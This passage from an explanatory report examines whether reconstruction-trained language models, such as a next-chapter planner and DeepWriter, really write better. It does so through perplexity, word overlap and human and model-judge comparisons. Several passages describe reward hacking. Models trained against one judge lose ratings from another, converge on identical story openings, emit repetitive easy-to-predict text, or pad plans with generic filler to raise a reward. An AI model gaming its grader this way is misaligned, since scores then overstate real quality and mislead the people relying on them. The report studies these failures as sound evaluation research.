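# Measuring whether reconstruction-trained models got better at open-ended work

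## What reconstruction training rewards, and two explanations for a better score

Reconstruction training is a way to improve a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text, without asking people to grade its work. A developer hides part of something a person has written and rewards the model for recovering that part or for helping another model recover it. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores each one, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A program can check the answer to a math problem or run tests on code. It can't check a short story in the same way, but it can compare a guess at a hidden passage with the original.

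Developers usually hope that reconstruction training will also make a model better at writing stories and scripts that have no original. They argue that a model that gets better at recovering good writing has learned something about how to write. Scores on such open-ended work often rise, but it is much harder to tell whether they rise because the model makes better choices or because it imitates its training texts more closely.

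### How hiding a text produces a score

*From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) sets out a general recipe. The training program picks a source text, then secretly makes and records a choice about it, such as which passage to remove. The model produces a piece of ordinary work, such as a summary or a story, from what remains visible. The program then poses a question about the secret, to be answered from the work alone, and checks the reply against the record, so no human has to mark anything. The weak point is the link between the question and the work, because if vocabulary alone gives the answer away, the training will reward vocabulary.

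Task builders have used three forms of reconstruction training. The first rewards output that makes the hidden text more predictable. *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) has a model plan the next chapter of a novel and rewards plans that make the author's real chapter easier to predict. *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (2025) takes a similar approach. *OPERA* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) collects several attempts at one writing prompt and rewards each partly by how many of the other attempts make a reference response less likely than it does.

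Other researchers compare the reconstruction with the original. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop*, reduce a screenplay to an outline, have a model rebuild the script, and have another model list the differences. The remaining form replaces recovery with detection. In Wang and colleagues' SpyRL, several players write from the same source, but one has a damaged copy, and all of them vote on which player had it.

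### Perplexity and word overlap

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assign a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity measures how well those probabilities fit a given text. For a text $y$ of $T$ tokens, following some context $x$,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

where $y_{<t}$ means the tokens before position $t$. If the model gives every token that actually occurs a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4. Perfect prediction gives 1, so lower means more predictable. Because the formula averages over tokens, a comma in a description of the weather counts for as much as the name of the murderer.

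Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowers this quantity directly by training the model to predict each next token of example texts. Because this is plain imitation, SFT on the same texts is a natural control for reconstruction training. Gurung and Lapata's version of reconstruction training rewards a plan rather than the prose itself, in the hope of teaching the model to plan. They explicitly assume that raising the likelihood of the real chapter also raises the quality of generated ones.

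Word-overlap scores are cruder. ROUGE-L, a common one, finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the attempt, recall is its length divided by the length of the original, and the usual score (F1) combines the two. *EAPO* (2026), a method for training models to answer open-ended questions, uses a character-level version of ROUGE-L as one of four parts of its reward. Li and colleagues reject word matching for scripts, arguing that two excellent scripts may share no exact wording.

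### Win rates, judges and blinding

When there is no original to compare with, experimenters usually ask a judge which of two texts is better. A system's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins, and 50% means a tie. The judge is often a model judge, a language model instructed to pick the better text or give a score. Model judges are cheap, but they have biases. Some favour whichever text comes first, so Wang and colleagues present every pair in both orders. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites a finding by Wataoka and colleagues that judges score low-perplexity text higher than human raters do. Jiang and colleagues chose a likelihood-based reward because they distrust model judges, but they still use model judges to measure their writing gains.

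The alternative is to use human readers, preferably blinded to who or what wrote each text. Blinding removes prejudice for or against machines, but not a reader's preference for a certain kind of sentence.

### Judgment, imitation and the grader's taste

Judgment here means making better choices about what to write and how to structure it, including where the training texts give no pattern to copy. Imitation means producing text closer in wording, style or habits to the corpus (the texts used in training), whether or not the result is better. The result often is better. If the corpus consists of good novels and the model starts out writing like a brochure, moving closer to the corpus is a real improvement for readers. But a model that has only picked up the style of mystery novels is little help to someone who wants a eulogy, and the broader claims about reconstruction training are true only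 if the training improves judgment.

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) raised a similar worry about models trained on the outputs of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. With more of this training data, the models' answers came to match ChatGPT's in length, word choice and authoritative tone, but could still be completely wrong.

A third explanation is that the model has learned to produce what its grader scores highly. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing models against one model judge, then rated them with a larger one trained on Reddit votes on human stories. In one run, the story-writing model's Elo rating from the larger judge rose to 803, then fell to 501 as training against the smaller judge continued. This shows that continued training against one grader can lower a model's rating from another. It doesn't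 prove that the stories got worse, because the larger judge is also only a model.

### A hidden chapter and two attempts

Suppose a developer hides the chapter of a country-house mystery in which Maud, an amateur detective, exposes the killer. Earlier chapters have let slip that the doctor's watch stopped on Sunday, yet the doctor swears he used it to time the victim's pulse on Monday night. The author's chapter contains this sentence:

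> The lamp guttered low as Maud laid the stopped watch upon the table.

One attempt, the letter version, has the author's diction:

> The lamp guttered low as Maud laid the crumpled letter upon the table.

The letter is a signed confession that no earlier chapter has mentioned, so the reveal comes from nowhere. The other attempt, the watch version, is plain:

> Maud put the doctor's watch down. It had not run since Sunday.

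The letter version scores much higher on word overlap. It contains eleven of the author's thirteen words in the same order, which gives it a ROUGE-L score of 0.85. The watch version shares only three ("Maud", "the", "watch") and scores 0.24.

For perplexity, suppose a second model reads each full attempt as a hint before predicting the author's real chapter, which is 3,000 tokens long. The letter version conveys the author's diction and makes every token 5% more probable, so perplexity falls by about 4.8%. The watch version reveals the solution, which makes 30 tokens ten times more probable and leaves the rest unchanged. Perplexity then falls by only 2.3%, so the letter version again scores better.

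A model judge might well choose the letter version too, for its atmosphere, unless the judge's instructions mention clues. An experienced mystery reader would probably choose the watch version, because an attentive reader could have solved the case.

All four rankings are illustrative rather than measured, and different numbers would reverse some of them. If the solution affected 100 tokens instead of 30, for example, the watch version would score better on perplexity. Whatever the numbers, a reveal built on a different well-planted clue could be just as good as the author's but would score lower in most comparisons with the original.

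### What each explanation predicts

The most direct test is to have an editor rewrite both attempts in the same neutral prose. A gain from better judgment should survive the rewrite, as in the watch version, while a gain from imitation should mostly disappear, as in the letter version. A gain from pleasing the grader could survive or disappear, depending on whether the grader favours surface features.

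Style can also be adjusted for statistically. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed blind votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They predicted each vote from which models were competing and from differences in formatting, length, vocabulary and sentence structure, then ranked the models with the effects of those differences removed. The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by ten places or more. But a longer answer may be more complete, so controlling for length can remove real quality, and the adjusted rankings did not show a better match with outside tests of capability. The problem is worse in fiction, where word choice is part of what readers value. An advantage that survives the adjustment is therefore good evidence of something beyond style, but losing it doesn't show that the advantage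 was only style.

Another prediction is that imitation should help less on prompts unlike the corpus. A held-out test uses the trained task with texts not in the training set. Gurung and Lapata, for example, keep whole books out of training. A transfer test uses a different task, with no reference text to recover. The kind of test matters here because a model can pass a held-out test by learning how novels of a certain kind usually go.

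The gap shows clearly in mathematics, where scoring is easy. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on maths problems, then tested them on other maths problems and on twelve tasks from other fields. Reinforcement learning raised the average maths score from 42.7 to 50.9 and the average elsewhere from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem did about as well on maths but clearly worse elsewhere, a difference that a held-out maths test alone would have missed.

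If plain SFT on the same texts produces the same gain, imitation is enough to explain it. A smaller gain from SFT makes judgment look more likely, but only if the comparison was fair. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning used eight attempts per problem, while SFT used one solution. When they gave SFT a matching number of attempts, about 138,000 including wrong ones, it caught up on the other tasks.

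*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) found that, for long answers that no program can check, rewarding reasoning that made the reference answer more likely only matched supervised fine-tuning (SFT). On mathematical proofs, one model reached a perplexity of 2.77 with either method. During the reward training, its reasoning shrank from about 226 tokens to 5, which made the training nearly the same as SFT. The experiments used small models, and the paper notes that another group eventually beat SFT after training for roughly ten times as long.

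Human readers, ideally experts, should notice better judgment and should not be swayed by tricks that work on a model judge. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, come closest to separating the two explanations within one experiment. They trained a small model to supply the next line of an everyday conversation, then had two annotators choose between its line and the real one without being told which was which.

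| Training | Average log-probability of the real line (higher is better) | Win rate against the real line |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Model judge compares the attempt with the real line | −4.4 (−10.2 with reasoning first) | no wins |
| SFT on real lines | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Reward for reasoning that makes the real line likelier | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training while human evaluations got much worse, a clear case of the grader explanation. The reconstruction reward did best, but SFT alone produced about four fifths of the gain over the untrained model. With 100 test conversations, the remaining 2.5 points could easily be chance. Without the SFT comparison, the whole improvement would have seemed to come from reasoning. The experiment provides little evidence about judgment itself, because the goal was to sound like the people in the data.

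The last prediction, that outputs will grow more alike, is the least reliable sign of imitation. Training after a model's initial stage seems to make its fiction less varied. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) traces a loss of variety in theme, emotion and style through successive stages in one model family. But the stage at which diversity collapses depends on the training data and the order of training steps, according to work by Karouzos and colleagues cited in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026). Imitation can also make outputs more varied. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), which covers essay feedback and maths problems, SFT reduced two standard measures of similarity among outputs by 12.6% and 20.6%, although the outputs were still far more alike than human work. That makes sense if the corpus is varied, because a model that imitates it well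 would produce varied outputs too.

Extreme sameness among outputs fits the grader explanation better. In one of Raychev and colleagues' highly rated runs, 94% of the stories opened with the same line, presumably because the judge kept rewarding it. To detect imitation, an experimenter has to compare the outputs with both the corpus and one another.

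## Next-chapter prediction: human preferences between story continuations

In their experiment on novels, Gurung and Lapata trained a model to plan the next chapter. A second model, which stayed fixed during training, turned each plan into prose, and people who work in creative writing compared the results. This makes the experiment a better test of judgment than most, since a gain can't come from the second model learning the style of published novels. The readers tended to prefer the chapters based on the trained model's plans, but each comparison had only 20 pairs, and some of the plans look odd when read closely.

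### The task and the books

Next-chapter prediction starts from a sketch of a novel's whole plot, a summary of the chapters so far, character sheets for the three main characters, the full text of the previous chapter and a synopsis of the next one. The synopsis averages about 7% of the length of the real chapter.

The planner doesn't have to invent the plot. It even has an outline of the ending, because the plot sketch condenses summaries of every chapter in the book. For one chapter of Liz Moore's *The God of the Woods*, the synopsis includes the fact that Peter tells Carl his son is missing. In the novel, Carl hears this over the telephone from a man he nods to at work and has spoken to perhaps twice. The planner has to turn that fact into something like the phone call, which takes judgment, but less than deciding that a boy should go missing.

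The corpus is 30 novels published in 2024 or later, so the models had probably not seen them before. Gurung and Lapata used 22 for training (1,004 chapters), four for choosing the best version of each model (162 chapters) and four for testing (181 chapters). Splitting by book keeps the planner from learning a test novel's characters or style from its other chapters. The test uses held-out books but does not measure transfer, because the test novels are popular fiction like the training novels, the notes have the same format, and each test item has a real chapter to recover.

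### How a plan earns its reward

Gurung and Lapata call their reward Verifiable Rewards via Completion Likelihood Improvement, or VR-CLI. It depends on how much a plan lowers the perplexity of the author's real chapter (how surprising the frozen writer finds it). With $x$ for the notes, $y$ for the real chapter and $a$ for the plan, the improvement is

$$I(x,y,a) = \left[1 - \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x, a)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x)}\right] \times 100$$

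If the real chapter has a perplexity of 20 given the notes alone and 19.7 given the notes and a plan, the improvement is 1.5%. The reward is 0 for an improvement below 0.05%, 0.5 from 0.05% up to 1%, 0.9 from 1% up to 2%, and 1 from 2% upwards. The planner writes 16 attempts for each chapter, and training makes the attempts with rewards above the average of those 16 more likely.

These thresholds are low because plans don't improve prediction much. On the test books, the trained planner's average improvement ranged from 0.60% for historical fiction to 1.68% for science fiction. The untrained planner's averages for those genres were −0.33% and 0.68%, so its plans made the real historical fiction chapters slightly harder to predict.

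As with the letter and watch versions of Maud's reveal, the reward can't show whether a gain came from a few tokens that give away the solution or from a tone that makes every token slightly more likely.

### What a frozen writer rules out

The planner and the writer both start as the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, but training changes only the planner. The writer therefore can't learn the vocabulary or sentence rhythms of the 22 training novels, and any improvement in the finished chapters has to come through the plan, which is ordinary readable text.

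That prevents the most direct kind of imitation, but a plan can still pass on wording. If it mentions a lamp guttering low while Maud lays something on the table, the frozen writer will probably copy the period diction along with the event. A plan can also pass on the habits of commercial fiction, such as ending each chapter on a revelation. Readers may well enjoy this imitation of plot, but it counts as judgment only if the planner uses the habit where it suits the story.

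The planner can also repeat its notes back to the writer, and training made it do this much more. The share of three-word sequences in its reasoning that did not appear in the notes fell from about 61% before training to 30% after. Restating the notes could be useful, since it puts the relevant facts in front of the writer, but it isn't much of a creative decision.

One pair of samples, for a chapter of Grady Hendrix's *Witchcraft for Wayward Girls*, shows how poorly the reward can match a plan's apparent quality. The untrained planner began with garbled placeholders, then gave a sensible scene-by-scene outline. Its plan improved perplexity by 1.50%. The trained planner mostly restated the notes, jumped ahead to what seems to be the end of the novel, and then said several times that the chapter "ends with a sense of closure". Its plan improved perplexity by 2.58%, enough for the full reward.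 A human writer would surely prefer the first plan. This is only one example, but the follow-up work discussed below suggests it wasn't a fluke.

### The readers' choices

Gurung and Lapata compared four systems:

- The base model writes the chapter directly from the notes.
- The untrained planner makes a plan first, and the same untrained model writes from it.
- The trained planner makes the plan, and the frozen model writes from it.
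- The SFT model has no planner. Supervised fine-tuning on the real chapters changes the writer itself.

The readers came from Prolific, an online platform for research participants. All had English as their main language and a job that involved creative writing. Each comparison used five chapters from each of the four test books, with one judgment per pair of continuations. Readers saw the notes rather than the novel and spent about half an hour on each pair. They chose between the two continuations on plot, characters, creativity, development, language and overall preference, and could call a tie.

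To summarise the choices, Gurung and Lapata used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise results into ratings. It gives each system a positive strength $s$ and assumes that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}$$

A system with three times another's strength should win three in four comparisons between them. The reported percentages are wins divided by wins plus losses, which is also the fitted probability when there are only two systems. Fitting one set of strengths to all six comparisons among the 7B systems changes the trained planner's percentages only slightly, from 76.5%, 64.7% and 90% to about 75%, 64% and 92%.

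The raw win rates in the paper's appendix count ties, so readers can work out the number of ties from the two sets of percentages. The table gives the overall preferences for the 7B model and a smaller 3B model, with 95% intervals calculated without the ties.

| Trained planner against | Wins–losses–ties | Preference without ties | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 7B | 13–4–3 | 76.5% | 53–90% |
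| Untrained planner, 7B | 11–6–3 | 64.7% | 41–83% |
| SFT model, 7B | 18–2–0 | 90.0% | 70–97% |
| Base model, 3B | 9–8–3 | 52.9% | 31–74% |
| Untrained planner, 3B | 10–6–4 | 62.5% | 39–82% |
| SFT model, 3B | 16–1–3 | 94.1% | 73–99% |

The comparison with the untrained planner matters most, because training is the only difference between the two systems. The 76.5% figure combines the effect of training with the effect of planning. Planning seems to help even without training, since the untrained 7B planner beat the base model 12 to 6, with two ties.

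The trained 3B planner was about level with the base model. Readers preferred the untrained 3B planner on creativity, by 8 to 5, and on language, by 8 to 6. Gurung and Lapata suggest that larger models are better able to learn useful reasoning for this task. That could be right, but the intervals for the two sizes overlap so much that there may be no real difference between them.

In early trials, readers almost always preferred the real chapter to the models' chapters, so Gurung and Lapata left real chapters out of the main study. Readers also nearly always preferred chapters from the 7B models to those from the 3B models, which suggests that increasing model size improved the chapters more than the training did.

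### How much 20 pairs can show

The trained planner won 13 of 20 pairs, a win rate of 65%. If the pairs are independent, the 95% interval for the true win rate runs from about 43% to 82%. This counts ties as non-wins, which is a bit harsh on the trained planner. Without the ties, it won 13 of 17, and the lower end of the interval is just above 50%. If readers had no preference, a split at least that lopsided would occur about one time in 20. A split at least as lopsided as the 11 to 6 result against the untrained planner would occur about one time in three.

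To tell a true preference of 65% from 50%, with an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.65 \times 0.35}}{0.65 - 0.5}\right)^2 \approx 85$$

independent pairs. Since ties carry no information about direction, and about 15% of the comparisons with the base model and the untrained planner ended in one, 100 pairs would be a safer target. That is five times what the study collected for each comparison.

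Twenty pairs are enough to detect a very large effect. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) trained a model to continue stories, using a reward based on written criteria with the story author's own continuation as the reference. The trained model beat its starting model in 19 of 20 blind comparisons, giving a confidence interval of 76% to 99% for its win rate. The researchers judged the pairs themselves, so the result needs repeating with outside readers.

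Gurung and Lapata's pairs also aren't fully independent, because they come from only four books. The paper reports results by genre, and the overlaps between genres imply a result for each book. Against the base model, the trained planner won all five comparisons for James S. A. Corey's *The Mercy of Gods*, the one science fiction novel, and won four and tied one for *The God of the Woods*. It won two, lost two and tied one for each of the other two books. So the whole advantage over the base model comes from two novels, and a different choice of four test books could easily have produced a much larger or smaller preference.

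Readers also disagreed with one another. As a check, three readers judged the same 20 pairs from the base model and the untrained planner. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement, was 0.21 for overall preference and 0.06 for language, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This disagreement makes a single judgment per pair quite noisy, though it doesn't favour either system.

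### What the readers might have been responding to

Human preference for the trained planner over the base model was 81.2% on creativity and 80.0% on language, but only 52.9% on plot, 52.9% on development and 46.7% on characters. If the planner had learned to build better chapters, the improvement should be clearest in plot and characters, where preferences were close to even.

That result is strange because only the planner was trained, and the same frozen model wrote the prose. Perhaps better plans give that model more vivid things to describe. Perhaps readers who liked a chapter overall rated its language higher too, which would fit with how little they agreed about language. The trained planner's advantage over the untrained one was more even, between 59% and 71% on every quality, which looks a little more like a general improvement in planning.

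Simple word counts don't explain the preferences. The trained planner's chapters averaged 1,480 words, against 1,487 for the base model and 1,568 for the untrained planner. The share of distinct words was 33.2%, 32.7% and 31.8%, respectively, and about 77% or 78% of three-word sequences were new relative to the notes for all three. Gurung and Lapata conclude that readers judged the content of the stories. The counts make it unlikely that readers were rewarding length or a wider vocabulary, but they can't rule out differences in tone, dialogue or pacing.

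ROUGE-L precision against the author's real chapter did rise, from 0.282 with the untrained planner to 0.306 with the trained one. The SFT model scored 0.308. Gurung and Lapata read this as a sign that both kinds of training led to more text taken directly from the notes. Whether or not they are right, the output shifted slightly towards existing wording even though the writer model was frozen.

Copying from the notes could have made chapters more appealing to these readers, who had the same notes as the model and had not read the book. A chapter that followed the notes closely would look faithful to the story. One reader preferred a trained-planner chapter partly because it followed the "established rebellion and witchcraft themes". A reader of the whole novel might want more surprise. The study can't separate these reactions because nobody judged the chapters without the notes.

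The 90% preference over SFT shows that the planner avoided the SFT model's particular failure, but not that it beats competent imitation. SFT should be the natural control here, but this model repeated itself so badly that Gurung and Lapata had to cut repeated passages automatically before showing its chapters to readers, and it still lost 17 to 3 to the base model it started from. They blame overfitting, where a model fits a small training set too closely, and expect that more data would help.

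A fairer control would keep the writer frozen and train the planner with SFT on detailed plans extracted from the real chapters. Both planners would then learn from the same books, and both could affect the prose only through their plans. If readers still preferred continuations from the planner trained with the reward, imitation of published plots would be a much weaker explanation for that preference.

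There is also some direct evidence that the reward tracks quality. Across 60 judgments, the perplexity improvement from a plan had a rank correlation of 0.33 with readers' preferences ($p = 0.01$). The 95% interval is roughly 0.08 to 0.54, so the two are probably related, but improvement accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in preference ranks. The 60 judgments pool three comparisons, apparently over the same 20 chapters, so they contain less information than judgments of 60 separate chapters would. The correlation also covers plans from only two planners, and it can't show what happens when a planner pushes the reward much higher.

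### The same kind of reward without a frozen writer

Kwiatkowski and colleagues, mostly at Meta, tested rewards of this kind on models that learn both to reason and to write the answer. For long answers, they used mathematical proofs and Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with responses. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models on each dataset, using the log-probability of the reference answer as the reward.

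In all four cases, perplexity matched that of SFT to two decimal places and hardly any written reasoning remained, the same pattern described earlier for one model on proofs.

| Model and data | Perplexity before training | After either method | Reasoning before and after reward training, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, proofs | 3.62 | 3.04 | 474 → 9 |
| Qwen, proofs | 3.27 | 2.77 | 226 → 5 |
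| Llama, Alpaca | 3.85 | 2.56 | 134 → 14 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 4.04 | 2.44 | 84 → 17 |

The token counts include formatting, which takes up five tokens even when there is no reasoning at all.

Rewarding the raw probability instead of its logarithm worked less well, and it produced no improvement on the proofs. The probability of reproducing a long text exactly is so close to zero that it gives the model almost nothing to learn from. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of training methods, also points out this problem. Perplexity avoids it by averaging over tokens.

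The difference from the experiment on novels shows up in the direction in which training pushes the model. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the model with adjustable parameters $\theta$, $x$ for the question, $z$ for the reasoning and $y$ for the reference answer. The update follows the average of

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) \;+\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

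The term before the plus sign makes helpful reasoning more likely. The term after it directly raises the probability of the reference answer, whatever the reasoning was, which is essentially SFT. When the writer is frozen, its parameters don't change, so the SFT term vanishes and the only way left to make a novelist's chapter more predictable is to write a more helpful plan.

Before training, reasoning made prediction worse in both experiments. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that untrained models predicted a reference answer better when it came straight after the question than when reasoning came in between, and that longer reasoning tended to go with worse prediction. Gurung and Lapata's untrained planner had an average improvement of −0.06% in early tests. In the Meta experiment, a model could gain by shortening its reasoning and learning the answers directly. The novel planner could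 not gain this way, because an empty plan would not improve prediction and so would receive no reward, and its reasoning stayed at around 800 words.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues preserved the reasoning by penalising the model for reasoning too briefly or drifting too far from the original model, but this made the reference answers less predictable. When they got the model used to answering after reasoning before they began the reward training, the reasoning stayed at 100 to 200 tokens, but the result still only matched SFT. With short, checkable maths answers, the reasoning recovered after an early dip, and on one benchmark Llama reached a perplexity of 2.21, against 2.63 for SFT. So the reward can teach useful reasoning, at least when the answer is short.

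The contrast is a good reason to freeze the writer. When the Meta models could improve their score by learning the answers directly, they did, and the written reasoning added nothing measurable. The gains from learning the answers directly also look much larger, though the comparison is rough because the texts and models differ. SFT cut perplexity by 15% to 40% in the four cases above, while plans for novels cut it by about 1%. Most of what makes human text predictable to a model is probably habits of wording and format rather than anything a plan could contain.

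These results don't show that the novel planner's gains were imitation. Kwiatkowski and colleagues scored long answers only by likelihood, which is what SFT optimises, and used no human readers. Two models with equal perplexity could still write answers of quite different quality. Proofs and instruction responses also don't require the kind of planning that a chapter does. The results are evidence against the idea that a likelihood reward will produce useful reasoning by itself, but much weaker evidence against the frozen-writer design.

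### Generic plans, and a reward that penalises them

Freezing the writer kept the plans long but not specific. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025) returned to next-chapter prediction in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* and found that the original reward led to heavy repetition and generic writing advice. One plan for *The God of the Woods* kept repeating how important the chapter was and how eager the reader would be to know what happens next.

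Repetition is a familiar problem when the reward is the likelihood of a model's own output. In an experiment from *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), a bonus of this kind more than tripled response length and cut the quality score from 3.98 to 1.91, as the model learned to write long, repetitive text that was easy to predict. VR-CLI can't be exploited this way because it scores a fixed chapter by a human author. The likelier explanation is that generic advice makes almost any novel chapter a little more predictable, perhaps by shifting the writer's predictions towards published fiction, and that the reward doesn't penalize filler.

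The fix that Gurung and colleagues chose targets this directly. They compute how much the plan improves the prediction of a random chapter $c'$ from a different book, and subtract half of that:

$$R = I(x, y, a) - 0.5\, I(x, c', a)$$

Suppose one plan makes every novel chapter 1% more predictable, and another makes only the right chapter 1% more predictable. The original reward gives both plans the same score, while the new reward gives the generic plan 0.5 and the specific plan 1.

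The plans became much more varied. The type-token ratio (distinct words divided by total words) rose from 0.046 to 0.136 for the final plans. For the same chapter of *The God of the Woods*, the new plan has an officer tell Louise, who is in a holding cell, that John Paul has accused her of involvement in Barbara's disappearance. Louise answers with defensive sarcasm while worrying about her younger brother. The accusation comes from the synopsis, but the sarcasm and worry are choices about how to write the scene, and they look more like judgment than anything in the older plan.

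Readers in the original human study preferred chapters from a planner whose reward left plenty of room for generic advice, so some of their preference may reflect a general push towards published fiction rather than better choices about a particular chapter. It is hard to say how much, because Gurung and colleagues didn't run the most useful test, which would have been to ask readers to compare chapters from the old and new rewards.

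A new human study used the same procedure, with 20 pairs per comparison. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the new reward ranked first of five systems. LiteReason, the paper's own method, ranked second. It replaces some of the written reasoning with internal vectors, cutting the reasoning's length from about 720 tokens to 190. The untrained planner ranked well below both. This is a second result in favour of training, this time with a better reward, but the paper reports fitted strengths rather than counts of wins and ties, and the samples are as small as before.

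Gurung and colleagues also tested the trained planner outside its own task. It scored 27.3% on difficult grade-school maths, the same as the untrained model, and 78.8% on a broad test of general knowledge, against 78.7%. Training on novels made almost no difference to these scores, and neither test involves writing. The paper includes a more relevant benchmark, in which a model judges whether a short story contains a plot hole. Training directly on that task raised accuracy from 57% to 89%. But Gurung and colleagues trained separate models for it and report no score for the chapter planner, so it remains unknown whether learning to predict chapters makes a model better at noticing plot holes.

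## DeepWriter: gains on writing benchmarks scored by models

Gurung and Lapata tested their planner on held-out examples of the task it was trained for. In September 2025, researchers at ByteDance and several universities released DeepWriter-8B, which they present as a general-purpose writer. Their paper, *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, tests it on stories, legal documents, advertising and reports, with no original text to recover. On some of these tests, the model scored close to GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024. But all the graders were models, and the researchers did not train the most obvious comparison, a model that learned from the same texts without plans.

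### Working backwards from a finished text

Reverse-engineered reasoning begins with a prompt $x$ and a finished text $y$ that answers it well. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model reads both and writes a plan that could have led to the text. A search then improves the plan one segment at a time. For each segment, the 32B model proposes rewrites, still with the finished text in view. The program puts each rewrite into the plan, measures the perplexity of the finished text given the prompt and the altered plan, and keeps the version with the lowest value. The original segment is also a candidate, so perplexity can't rise. The search stops at a target perplexity or after a fixed number of rounds. Its aim is to find the plan

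$$z^* = \arg\min_{z} \mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x, z)$$

The developers did all the reconstruction while preparing the data. They then used ordinary SFT to teach Qwen3-8B-Base, which had no earlier training as an assistant, to produce each plan followed by its text. Unlike the frozen writer in the novel experiment, this model learns the finished texts word by word, so it can pick up their vocabulary and style directly, whatever the plans contribute.

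The texts include popular stories from a Reddit writing forum, out-of-copyright classics for which GPT-4o generated matching prompts, and answers from two collections used to train chatbots. At least one of these, LongWriter-6K, is machine-written. About 16,000 prompts yielded 20,000 plans. The developers added 17,000 reasoning examples, mostly in maths, code and science, to preserve the model's general abilities.

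Like the reward for the novel planner, the search doesn't distinguish between plans that supply the solution and plans that supply the wording. Here the 32B model is also given the finished text, so it can easily pass on wording. The instructions forbid copying but also call for a rough draft inside the plan, and the search keeps whichever rewrite predicts the text best. The paper doesn't report how much wording the plans share with their texts.

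The instructions also tell the 32B model to think aloud, with phrases such as "Hmm" and "Wait, that's a bit...". The model already has the finished text, so these phrases don't record real hesitation. They may still teach the smaller model to consider alternatives when it has no finished text.

### What the benchmarks contain

DeepWriter's developers used the first three benchmarks in this table. The fourth matters for a later experiment.

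| Benchmark | Prompts | Work involved | Scoring by a model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| WritingBench | 1,000 | Documents in six fields, often with long source material | Five criteria written for each prompt |
| HelloBench | 647 | Long answers, summaries, chat, continuations and creative pieces | Criteria fixed for each type of task |
| LongBench-Write | 120 | Short prompts with a required length | Six fixed qualities, such as relevance and accuracy |
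| Creative Writing v3 | 32, three attempts each | Creative pieces | A rubric, then paired comparisons |

Wu, Mei and colleagues (2025) built *WritingBench* by having ChatGPT and Claude draft realistic requests. Thirty annotators collected source material such as financial statements and legal templates, and five experts revised the prompts. In one example, reproduced in *R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model has to act as the marketing director of a shopping centre and plan a week of anniversary events on a budget of 500,000 yuan. For each prompt, a language model writes five criteria, a judge scores the answer from 1 to 10 on each, and the final score is the average.

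Criteria tailored to each prompt seem to help model scores match human judgments. Wu and colleagues had five annotators with linguistic training compare pairs of answers to 300 prompts. Claude 3.5 agreed with the annotators 87% of the time with tailored criteria, against 65% with one general set. A smaller "critic" model, trained to do the scoring, agreed 83% of the time. But each pair came from two models chosen at random from a group whose average scores ranged from about 5 to 8.5 out of 10. An ablation (a test that removes one ingredient of the training) requires choosing between two versions of the same model, which is harder.

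Scores from different papers aren't directly comparable. WritingBench originally had 1,239 prompts, but its maintainers switched to 1,000 prompts with revised criteria in April 2025, and their leaderboard now multiplies scores by ten, according to the project notes on Ecosyste.ms. Codesota's *WritingBench* page lists the judge as either Claude Sonnet 4 or the critic. DeepWriter's developers used Claude 3.7 for WritingBench and LongBench-Write, and GPT-4o for HelloBench. Liu and colleagues used the critic for WritingBench and Claude 3.7 for HelloBench.

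Creative Writing v3 is part of EQ-Bench, a set of tests that began with emotional intelligence. Codesota's *EQ-Bench Creative Writing Benchmark v3* page lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge. The model scores each piece against a rubric, then compares pieces in pairs to produce a rating like those used in chess.

### DeepWriter's scores and ablations

The last column below is the plain average of WritingBench's six fields. The bottom four rows are ablations.

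| Model | LongBench-Write | HelloBench, questions | HelloBench, creative | WritingBench, literature | WritingBench, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 97.8 | 83.9 | 93.2 | 79.37 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o | 83.1 | 83.7 | 87.6 | 77.91 | 75.7 |
| Claude 3.5 | 89.3 | 82.9 | 88.3 | 59.36 | 60.4 |
| LongWriter-8B | 76.5 | 80.1 | 82.6 | 52.08 | 53.0 |
| **DeepWriter-8B** | 91.3 | 82.6 | 87.5 | 70.57 | 71.8 |
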